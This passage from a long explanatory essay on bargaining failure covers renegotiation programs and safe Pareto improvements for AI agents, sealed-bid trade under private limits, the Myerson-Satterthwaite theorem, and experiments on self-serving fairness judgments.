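| 50 cents | 50 cents | 50 cents each |
| 60 cents | 60 cents | a full division that gives X between 40 and 60 cents |

With maximums of 30 cents, the programs reach the same point as they would under Armstrong's flat cap if both parties considered 70 cents their fair share, but the cap now applies only after the demands conflict.

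In the last row, the acceptable outcomes overlap and the selection rule determines who gets the extra money. Programs with no shared list could fail here. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the parties have no reason to fight over the selection rule, because each can adjust its set to offset a rule that favours the other. They should then expect the same results under any rule and accept whichever one somebody suggests.

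That argument only shifts the dispute to the choice of sets. As in the earlier cases of overlap, X can still gain by lowering Y's maximum, but both lose if Y also lowers X's.

### The payoff that each party can secure

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, each party will be willing to renegotiate at least up to the point where each gets the lowest payoff it receives anywhere on the Pareto frontier. They call this point the Pareto meet minimum, a term from the economist Matthew Rabin. In the scheduling example, the frontier runs from (3, 1) to (1, 3), so the guaranteed payoffs are (1, 1).

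Offering this floor unconditionally could lower X's own payoff. Suppose the two programs would otherwise settle on (1.5, 0.5). If X's program always accepted (1, 1) as well, the selection rule might choose (1, 1), and X would lose 0.5. So X's program first works out the result without any additions, then adds only outcomes that raise Y's payoff to 1 and leave X with at least 1.5.

X can't end up worse off by making this addition if Y's program doesn't respond by narrowing its own set. Either Y's program accepts none of the new outcomes and nothing changes, or it accepts some and the result is at least as good for X as before. The second case assumes a selection rule that never makes anyone worse off when the new options are all improvements on the old result. Y can reason the same way and add outcomes that leave X at 1.5 and give Y at least 1. Both programs now accept (1.5, 1).

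When the parties are dividing a dollar, the same construction sets each party's floor at zero, because the frontier includes divisions in which X gets nothing and divisions in which Y gets nothing. X adds every outcome in which Y gets nothing, Y adds every outcome in which X gets nothing, and the only outcome both add is (0, 0). Two parties that each demanded 70 cents are therefore guaranteed only what they would have had anyway. To reach 30 cents each, they must choose to be more generous than the theorem requires.

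The floor matters much more when failure is worse than surrender. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains the result for a general audience. Its continuation on the LessWrong forum describes two countries dividing a territory worth 100. If their demands clash, they fight a war in which each loses 50. The floor guarantees each country at least zero, which is what it would get by peacefully giving up the whole territory, so it protects both from the losses of war but doesn't secure them any of the territory's value.

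The post compares this with earlier proposals by Yudkowsky and Armstrong, which also secure the floor if both parties adopt them. DiGiovanni and colleagues add an argument that each party would independently choose to take part.

### Why the guarantee stops there

Suppose X also offered outcomes that gave Y more than the floor. Y might then remove X's favourite outcomes from its own set to make sure of getting one of the outcomes X added, which would leave X worse off for having made the offer. X can therefore no longer assume that Y will keep its set unchanged.

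Repeating the renegotiation doesn't raise the guarantee either, even if every round must improve on the last. Suppose the parties have ten rounds to divide the dollar. X expects Y to let it have at least 99 cents by the last round, so X plans to concede a tenth of a cent per round. Y expects the same of X and makes the same plan. Both gain a little in every round, but they finish with one cent each and lose the other 98.

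Each party in this example makes the best choice given what it believes, but both beliefs are wrong. DiGiovanni and colleagues deliberately allow for such mistakes because parties with accurate beliefs about each other would rarely make incompatible demands. The example shows that no better guarantee is possible under their assumptions, but not how often real negotiators would do this badly.

### Whether cheaper failure leads to larger demands

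Suppose X can get 50 cents for certain by asking for half. If X demands 70 cents, Y may give in, but otherwise their demands clash. The next table shows how confident X must be that Y will give in for the larger demand to be the better choice.

| X's payoff if the demands clash | Chance of Y giving in above which X demands 70 cents |
|---|---|
| a loss of 50 cents | 83% |
| nothing | 71% |
| 30 cents | 50% |

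Making failure less harmful therefore encourages X to demand more, unless something stops X from taking the fallback into account. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. If Y expects X to behave this way, Y may refuse to renegotiate.

One safeguard is for X to make the same demand whether or not Y agrees to renegotiate, so that agreeing doesn't weaken Y's position. The agenda calls this participation independence. The programs in the 2024 paper meet this condition because the parties choose them independently and each program makes the same opening demand whether or not its opponent renegotiates.

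But X may have chosen a high demand because it expected Y to renegotiate. X might demand 60 cents from everyone when it would have demanded only 50 if it had known that Y would refuse. A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, rules this out by requiring X to demand what it would have demanded with that knowledge. According to the agenda, some researchers consider the stricter condition important, but the precise argument for it is less clear. One practical advantage is that if Y refuses to renegotiate, X's demand is no higher than it would have been without the fallback, so a real conflict is no more likely.

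DiGiovanni and colleagues also limit the fallback itself. The floor gives Y no more than Y would get by conceding everything, so Y can't profit by provoking a clash to collect it. But the fallback still makes aggression less risky for a party that hopes its opponent will back down. In the table, the required confidence falls from 83 percent to 71 percent when failure pays zero instead of losing 50 cents.

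Their theorem deals with the remaining incentive by assuming X is certain that offering the floor won't make Y bargain harder. They defend this assumption by arguing that Y would gain nothing by punishing X for an offer that only makes both parties better off.

Lukas Finnveden pointed out a flaw in that defence. In the published construction, X's program offers the floor to any opponent that uses the same general type of program. Y can therefore narrow its set to hold out for more, knowing it risks a payoff of zero instead of a war. In the *Update for readers*, one of the researchers accepts that the argument is "pretty questionable" as it stands. The suggested fix is for X to offer the floor only if Y doesn't become more demanding in response. The researcher calls this promising but is not very confident that it works. The 2026 agenda still lists it as something to confirm, so the formal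 guarantee is weakest where a less harmful failure might change behaviour.

### Leaving the incentives unchanged

Another approach leaves the parties' incentives unchanged. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, look for agreements that replace a game with a better one that has the same strategic structure. Each party's new payoff must equal its old payoff multiplied by a positive number m, plus a constant c. As with Nash's utilities, this changes only the unit and the zero point, so the parties should play as before.

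When the parties are dividing a dollar, this requirement rules out any improvement. Suppose they might end up at (0.7, 0.3), at (0.3, 0.7) or with no deal. The first two outcomes already use the whole dollar, so neither party can get more in either one without the other getting less. X's payoffs of 0.7 and 0.3 must therefore both stay the same, which is possible only if m is 1 and c is 0. X must then still get zero if there is no deal. Payments between the parties don't help, because they can't add to the dollar.

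The parties can still benefit from the wasted money by selling the right to it in advance. In the earlier demand game with random demands of one third or two thirds, the parties lose a third of the dollar on average. Under Sauerberg and Oesterheld's scheme, X and Y take only what that game would have paid them, and an outsider collects the rest. If the outsider pays a third of a dollar in advance and the parties split it equally, each averages 50 cents instead of 33 cents.

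Each party receives half the price whatever it demands, so the payment gives neither a reason to demand more. The scheme resembles the earlier suggestion of giving disputed money to Charlie and has a similar weakness, because an outsider who has bought the right profits from failed deals and would pay X to be stubborn. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that the outsider has no other contact with the parties. They also assume that X and Y make no other commitments before the sale, since the two could otherwise raise the price by promising to bargain badly. Finally, the parties must not infer anything about each other from the price, which an escrow account can keep hidden until they have played.

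### What the 2026 agenda leaves open

The agenda questions several other assumptions behind the 2024 result, including that both parties commit at the same moment. A real party might announce its demand early to influence the other. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument still holds without simultaneous commitment, but says it needs to check this more precisely.

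The programs can also verify exactly how their opponents would have behaved in other circumstances. Without this ability, Y can't tell whether X raised its demand because Y agreed to renegotiate. And parties may react to crude signals instead of inspecting each other's code in detail. For instance, an opponent that refuses to renegotiate might bargain harder against anyone known to accept fallbacks.

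A surrogate goal is one possible way around the verification problem. An AI system gives its successor an additional goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the original one, so that opponents direct their threats at the new goal. If an opponent carries out such a threat, it damages something the original system never valued. The opponent would need to verify only that the successor has the new goal.

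Surrogate goals may work only if the system adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. A successor that already has the surrogate goal has a reason to keep its demands moderate, because it could lose something it cares about if they provoke a threat. If the original system sets the demands first, it can ask for more without risking anything it cares about.

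## Failed deals between people whose acceptable ranges overlap

The programs that renegotiate by reading each other's code have exact information about what every outcome is worth to both sides, which a buyer and a seller usually lack. If the buyer would pay up to 60 cents for an object and the seller would accept as little as 40, any price in between suits both. But neither knows the other's limit, and each has a reason to hide their own, so they may fail to make a deal that both wanted.

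People can also fail to settle when they have the same information, because each sincerely thinks they deserve more than the other will give. To an outsider, a sincere refusal looks the same as a bluff, but researchers can partly tell them apart with experiments.

### Sealed bids when neither side knows the other's limit

Chatterjee and Samuelson, in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), analysed a sale in which the buyer and seller submit sealed offers. In the usual version, described in *The sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989), the buyer and seller trade if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, at a price halfway between the two offers.

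Let v be the most the buyer would pay and c the least the seller would accept. Each knows their own limit, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a dollar.

If both bid their true limits, they trade whenever the buyer's limit, v, is above the seller's, c. But a buyer with a limit of 60 cents does better against an honest seller by bidding 40. The buyer misses the sales in which the seller's limit is between 40 and 60 cents but pays less in all the others, and its average gain rises from 9 cents to 12. The seller has the same reason to ask for more than its limit.

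To find an equilibrium, suppose the seller's asks run evenly upward from a lowest ask L, and the buyer is considering a slightly higher bid than p. The increase raises the price by half as much in every sale the buyer would have made anyway, which means every ask between L and p. It also brings in sales at asks just above p, each worth v − p to the buyer. The two effects balance when

v − p = (p − L)/2, so p = (2v + L)/3.

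The seller faces the mirror image. If H is the buyer's highest bid, the seller's best ask s satisfies

s − c = (H − s)/2, so s = (2c + H)/3.

The lowest ask comes from a seller with a limit of zero, so L = H/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with a limit of one dollar, so H = (2 + L)/3. Solving these two equations gives L = 1/4 and H = 3/4, and the strategies are

buyer's bid = 2v/3 + 1/12, seller's ask = 2c/3 + 1/4.

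The bid reaches the ask only if the buyer's limit is at least 25 cents above the seller's. The buyer with a limit of 60 cents bids about 48, and the seller with a limit of 40 asks for about 52, so there is no sale.

On a square that shows every pair of limits, the buyer's limit v is above the seller's limit c in half the area. The pairs that trade fill a triangle with two sides of 3/4 and an area of 9/32, so 9/16 of the mutually beneficial deals succeed and 7/16 fail. The deals that fail are those with the smallest possible gains. Averaged over all pairs, the possible gain is 1/6 of a dollar, and the parties realise 9/64 of a dollar, or about 84 percent of the possible gain.

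This is only one equilibrium. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of them. In one equilibrium, the buyer bids 50 cents if its limit is at least that high and zero otherwise, while the seller asks for 50 cents if its limit is no higher than that and a dollar otherwise. Neither gains by changing its strategy alone, and they realise 75 percent of the possible gain. In another, the buyer always bids zero and the seller always asks for a dollar, so they never trade, yet neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. Nash's demand game also has an equilibrium without agreement, in which both parties demand everything.

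The 1989 paper calls these results discouraging for anyone who wants to use the procedure, but adds that it might still work if people keep to the linear strategies. Experiments suggest that people roughly do keep to them. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight experiments in which participants captured a large part of the possible gains and bid in a way qualitatively consistent with the linear equilibrium. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports two more experiments, each with 50 rounds, in settings where theory predicts heavy exaggeration. The bids agreed well with Chatterjee and Samuelson's solution. People with a private limit and a reason to misstate it therefore do so, by about as much as the theory predicts.

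### Why another rule can't rescue every deal

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this loss is unavoidable. Their theorem applies when each party's limit is private and independent of the other's, and neither can be sure beforehand whether a deal is possible. No procedure can then meet all of these conditions in equilibrium:

- The parties trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does.
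- Neither expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal adds money.

The theorem applies not only to auctions but also to protocols with mediators, several rounds of offers or shared random draws, as long as both parties use whatever strategy serves them best.

The proof is short when the buyer's limit, v, and the seller's limit, c, are each spread evenly between zero and a dollar. A buyer can pretend to have a slightly lower limit. To remove the incentive to do so, the procedure must make the buyer's expected gain rise with v at a rate equal to the buyer's chance of trading. If trade always happens when v is above c, that chance is v, so the buyer must expect to gain at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 of a dollar over all buyers. By the same argument, sellers must also gain at least 1/6 on average. Together they need at least 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6 on average, so an outsider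 would have to supply the rest.

The parties can reduce the amount needed to keep both honest by giving up the deals with the smallest gains. If they trade only when v − c is at least g, honesty requires (1 − g)³/3, while trade creates (1 − g)²(1 + 2g)/6. These are equal when g is 1/4, which is the gap in the linear equilibrium. The sealed-bid auction therefore does as well in this case as any procedure without a subsidy.

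The theorem doesn't apply when both parties know that some deal is acceptable to both. If every buyer would pay at least 50 cents and every seller would accept 50, a fixed price of 50 cents always produces a deal. Dividing a dollar is a case like this, because any split is better for both parties than nothing.

### Exaggerating a limit and exaggerating a fair point

A buyer who would pay 60 cents but claims a limit of 48 has misstated a fact about itself. X, who names (0.6, 0.4) as fair, may believe that and still be willing to accept 45 cents, because the fair point is what X thinks it should get, not the least it would accept.

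The two kinds of exaggeration also cause different problems. When X claims a fair point that favors itself in the dollar example, Y still knows that there is a dollar to divide, and a cap rule can hold X's payoff to what Y considers fair. But when a buyer understates its limit, the seller can't tell whether the buyer is bluffing or can't offer more. The only penalty for understating it too much is a lost sale, which also hurts the seller.

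Failed bids can reveal both parties' true limits. In the linear equilibrium a higher limit always means a higher bid, so anyone who sees bids of 48.3 and 51.7 cents can work out that the limits were 60 and 40. Both parties would then know that they had missed a gain of 20 cents and would want to reopen the talks. But if buyers expected a second chance, they would lose less from a failed first bid and would have a reason to bid lower. The fallback in the renegotiation protocols raised the same concern.

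### Biased readings of the same evidence

People form self-serving ideas of fairness even when they have nothing to negotiate. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, describe an earlier study by Messick and Sentis in which one person had worked 7 hours for $25 and another had worked 10. Participants thought $35.24 was fair pay for the 10-hour worker when they imagined themselves in that position, but only $30.29 when they imagined someone else in it.

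Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer tested whether self-serving biases prevent settlements in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Participants played the plaintiff and the defendant in an accident case, and learned their roles either before or after reading the case file. Those who learned their roles afterwards showed no self-serving bias and settled more readily.

This is good evidence that the bias is sincere. By the time they negotiated, both groups had the same file, the same stakes and the same reasons to bargain hard. If people inflated their claims only as a tactic, it would not have mattered when they learned their roles.

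The size of the effect is less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, participants who knew their roles from the start settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication successful. They also found that the self-serving weighing of legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing one's role.

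In the 1997 experiment, Babcock and her colleagues tried to remove the bias from people who already knew their roles. They gave 49 pairs of business students 27 pages of material on a collision between a car and a motorcycle, over which the plaintiff was suing for $100,000. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes both sides made sealed offers, and if the offers overlapped, the pair settled at the midpoint. Each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they never settled, the plaintiff received $30,560, the amount a real judge had awarded after reading the same file. The students' results counted toward their course grades.

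Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award and earned a bonus for a close guess. About half the pairs also read a note saying that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and were asked to list those weaknesses.

| | No list | List of weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's guess | $21,783 | $4,676 |

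The lists stayed private, so a student gained no advantage over the opponent by writing one. Writing the list also didn't change the payoffs or the midpoint rule, so the reward for an inflated offer stayed the same. It did change what the students believed, and far more of them settled. Students earned a bonus for accurate guesses, so they probably weren't misreporting their guesses as a tactic. Still, only ten of the 49 pairs failed to settle, so the percentages are imprecise.

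In the ten pairs that failed to settle, the plaintiff's guess was $41,800 higher than the defendant's on average, compared with $6,562 in the pairs that settled. A pair that never settled paid at least $50,000 in fees between them, all of which they would have saved by settling at the first offer. That saving is larger than the $41,800 gap, so a pair with the average gap initially had room for a deal that would have left both sides better off by their own estimates. Each missed round reduced the possible saving by $10,000, and by the third offer the overlap would have disappeared. Optimism about the judge narrows the range of acceptable deals, as it does in final-offer arbitration, and delay narrows it further.

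Warning people about the bias doesn't help. In earlier work by the same researchers, participants who learned about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune. Experience may not help much either, since a negotiator who loses in court can blame the judge. Babcock and Loewenstein also review a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where professional negotiators showed a similar bias.

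### Sincere disagreement that leaves no acceptable deal

Birkeland and Tungodden, in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, show that talks can fail even if nobody bluffs and everybody knows everything. In their model, people care about money and also dislike departures from what they consider their fair share. If X thinks its fair share is s, then a share x is worth

x − β(x − s)²

to X, where β is the weight that X gives to fairness. No deal is worth zero. An X with a weight of zero accepts any positive share, while a larger weight leads X to refuse deals that it finds too unfair. The smallest share X will accept is

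(1 + 2βs − √(1 + 4βs))/(2β).

Suppose two executives are dividing a bonus. The first produced four times as much as the second, but the second's product sold at twelve times the price. The first therefore accounts for four fifths of the output, and the second for three quarters of the value. If each believes in the principle that favours them, the first claims 80 cents of every dollar and the second claims 75. With a weight of 8, the first will accept no less than 54 cents, and the second no less than 50. These minimums add up to $1.04, so no division satisfies both.

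Birkeland and Tungodden consider a weight of 8 realistic because two earlier studies, one of them co-written by Tungodden, imply average weights of 6.0 and 7.7. By their formula, the executives in their example still fail to agree at 7.7, but at 6.0 their minimums add up to about 98 cents, so a deal is possible.

Smaller disagreements rarely rule out a deal in this model. If X and Y each sincerely claim 60 cents and have a weight of 8, each will accept as little as 38 cents, so both will accept any split that gives X between 38 and 62 cents. The overlap would disappear only if their weights exceeded 50. If such a pair fails to agree, the cause is probably something else, such as hidden limits or a tactical refusal to concede.

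The model also shows why someone might fake a sincere belief about what is fair. Birkeland and Tungodden prove that when the parties use the Nash solution, a person who gets less than they consider fair would get more if they considered a larger share fair. With both claims at 60 cents and both weights at 8, X gets 50 cents. If X instead considers 70 cents fair, X gets about 54. Above roughly 90 cents, X would refuse everything that Y could accept, and both would get nothing. If X only pretends to consider 70 cents fair and Y is convinced, X still gets about 54.

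When the parties agree about what is fair, there is always a deal both accept. Birkeland and Tungodden leave out cases where each party would give the other more than the other asks for, because they think self-serving judgments make such cases rare. Generous claims cause failures in programs with opposed lists, but if Birkeland and Tungodden are right, these failures are less of a concern for people than failures from rival claims.

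The paper supports the model with an experiment that Birkeland ran in 2013. Participants earned money by typing text at a high or low price per word, which the experimenter assigned at random. Pairs then bargained over their combined earnings by alternating offers, and the pot shrank by 4 percent with each round of delay. Standard theory predicts a nearly equal split regardless of who earned the money.

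All 15 pairs whose members had the same output and price split the money equally. Of the 97 pairs whose members differed in output or price, 51 percent agreed on an unequal split. These 97 pairs also took longer. Bargaining went past five rounds in 22 of them but in only one of the 15 equal pairs, and by then the pot had lost nearly a fifth of its value. Birkeland and Tungodden note that other experiments in which people have prior entitlements, such as Gächter and Riedl's, also tend to end in unequal splits.

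The delays could reflect either a sincere clash of principles or calculated self-interest, since both would produce much the same behavior. In a questionnaire afterwards, 96 percent of the participants said that an unequal split was justifiable when output or price differed. But self-interested participants also had reason to argue only in those cases. When output and price were equal, neither side had a respectable argument for more than half, and when they differed, each side could choose the argument that would bring it more money. The timing of the roles separated these explanations in the lawsuit, but this experiment can't separate them.

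### Splitting the difference outside the laboratory

In ordinary markets, buyers and sellers who don't know each other's limits often meet halfway. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, examined complete records of offers from seven settings: used cars, insurance injury claims, a Spanish game show, rickshaw rides in India, housing, tariff talks between countries, and eBay. In all seven, new offers clustered at the midpoint of the previous two. If a seller asks for $200 and the buyer offers $160, the seller's next offer is often $180.

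A midpoint offer was also more likely to succeed than one slightly better for the person receiving it. Someone who cared only about the price would never prefer the worse offer, so Keniston and colleagues interpret the midpoint as a social norm.

They explain the norm by what each side can infer from the other's refusal. Suppose a seller asks for $100 and the buyer refuses and offers $50. For all the seller can tell from that refusal, the buyer might pay almost $100. If the seller then refuses $50, the buyer knows only that the seller might accept just over $50. The gain from a deal could therefore be almost $50, and a price of $75 would divide it equally.

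A price halfway between the opening offers may divide the real gain unequally or prevent a deal. If the buyer will pay at most $90 and the seller will accept no less than $70, opening offers of $50 and $100 give a price of $75, which leaves the buyer with a gain of $15 and the seller with $5. If the buyer had opened at $30 instead, the midpoint would have been $65, which the seller would refuse even though both would accept any price from $70 to $90.

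Buyers can gain from making low offers under the norm, as they can under the midpoint rule, but only up to a point. Sellers were less likely to propose the midpoint when the buyer's last offer was extremely low, so a buyer who opens with such a bid may lose the benefit of the norm.

The used-car records come from professional dealers and large companies that negotiate after the bidding at an auction falls short of the seller's reserve price. They cover 21,734 negotiations with at least three offers each, and 59 percent of these negotiations ended in a sale. Some of the buyers and sellers in the other 41 percent may have had no price they would both accept. The offers alone don't show how many could have made a deal, because each side's limit is private.

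### Programs trained to different standards

The programs that Stastny and colleagues tested in 2021 failed to cooperate even though each knew the other's payoffs and had no private limit to misstate. In the simplest game, two programs repeatedly choose between two options and get nothing unless they choose the same one. One option gives the larger total payoff and the other gives more equal payoffs. Both programs prefer either match to a mismatch, so their acceptable outcomes overlap.

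Programs trained together learned matching standards of fairness. When the researchers paired programs from separate training runs, those with the same standard did slightly worse, and those with different standards did much worse. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the one obvious goal, separately trained programs cooperated without trouble. This comparison suggests that the clash of standards caused the poor results.

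In the simple game, two programs that could switch between standards failed to cooperate only when they had no standard in common. A designer can still bias such a program towards a preferred standard by making it try that standard more often, but it will then cooperate less reliably with opponents that seldom try that one.

These were small programs trained for single games, and they couldn't misrepresent what an outcome was worth to them. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unrealistic to assume each side's payoffs are known to the other, since the people or companies behind real negotiating systems have reasons not to disclose their preferences honestly. Such systems could then fail to reach a deal because the worst terms each side would accept are private, as well as because their standards of fairness conflict.
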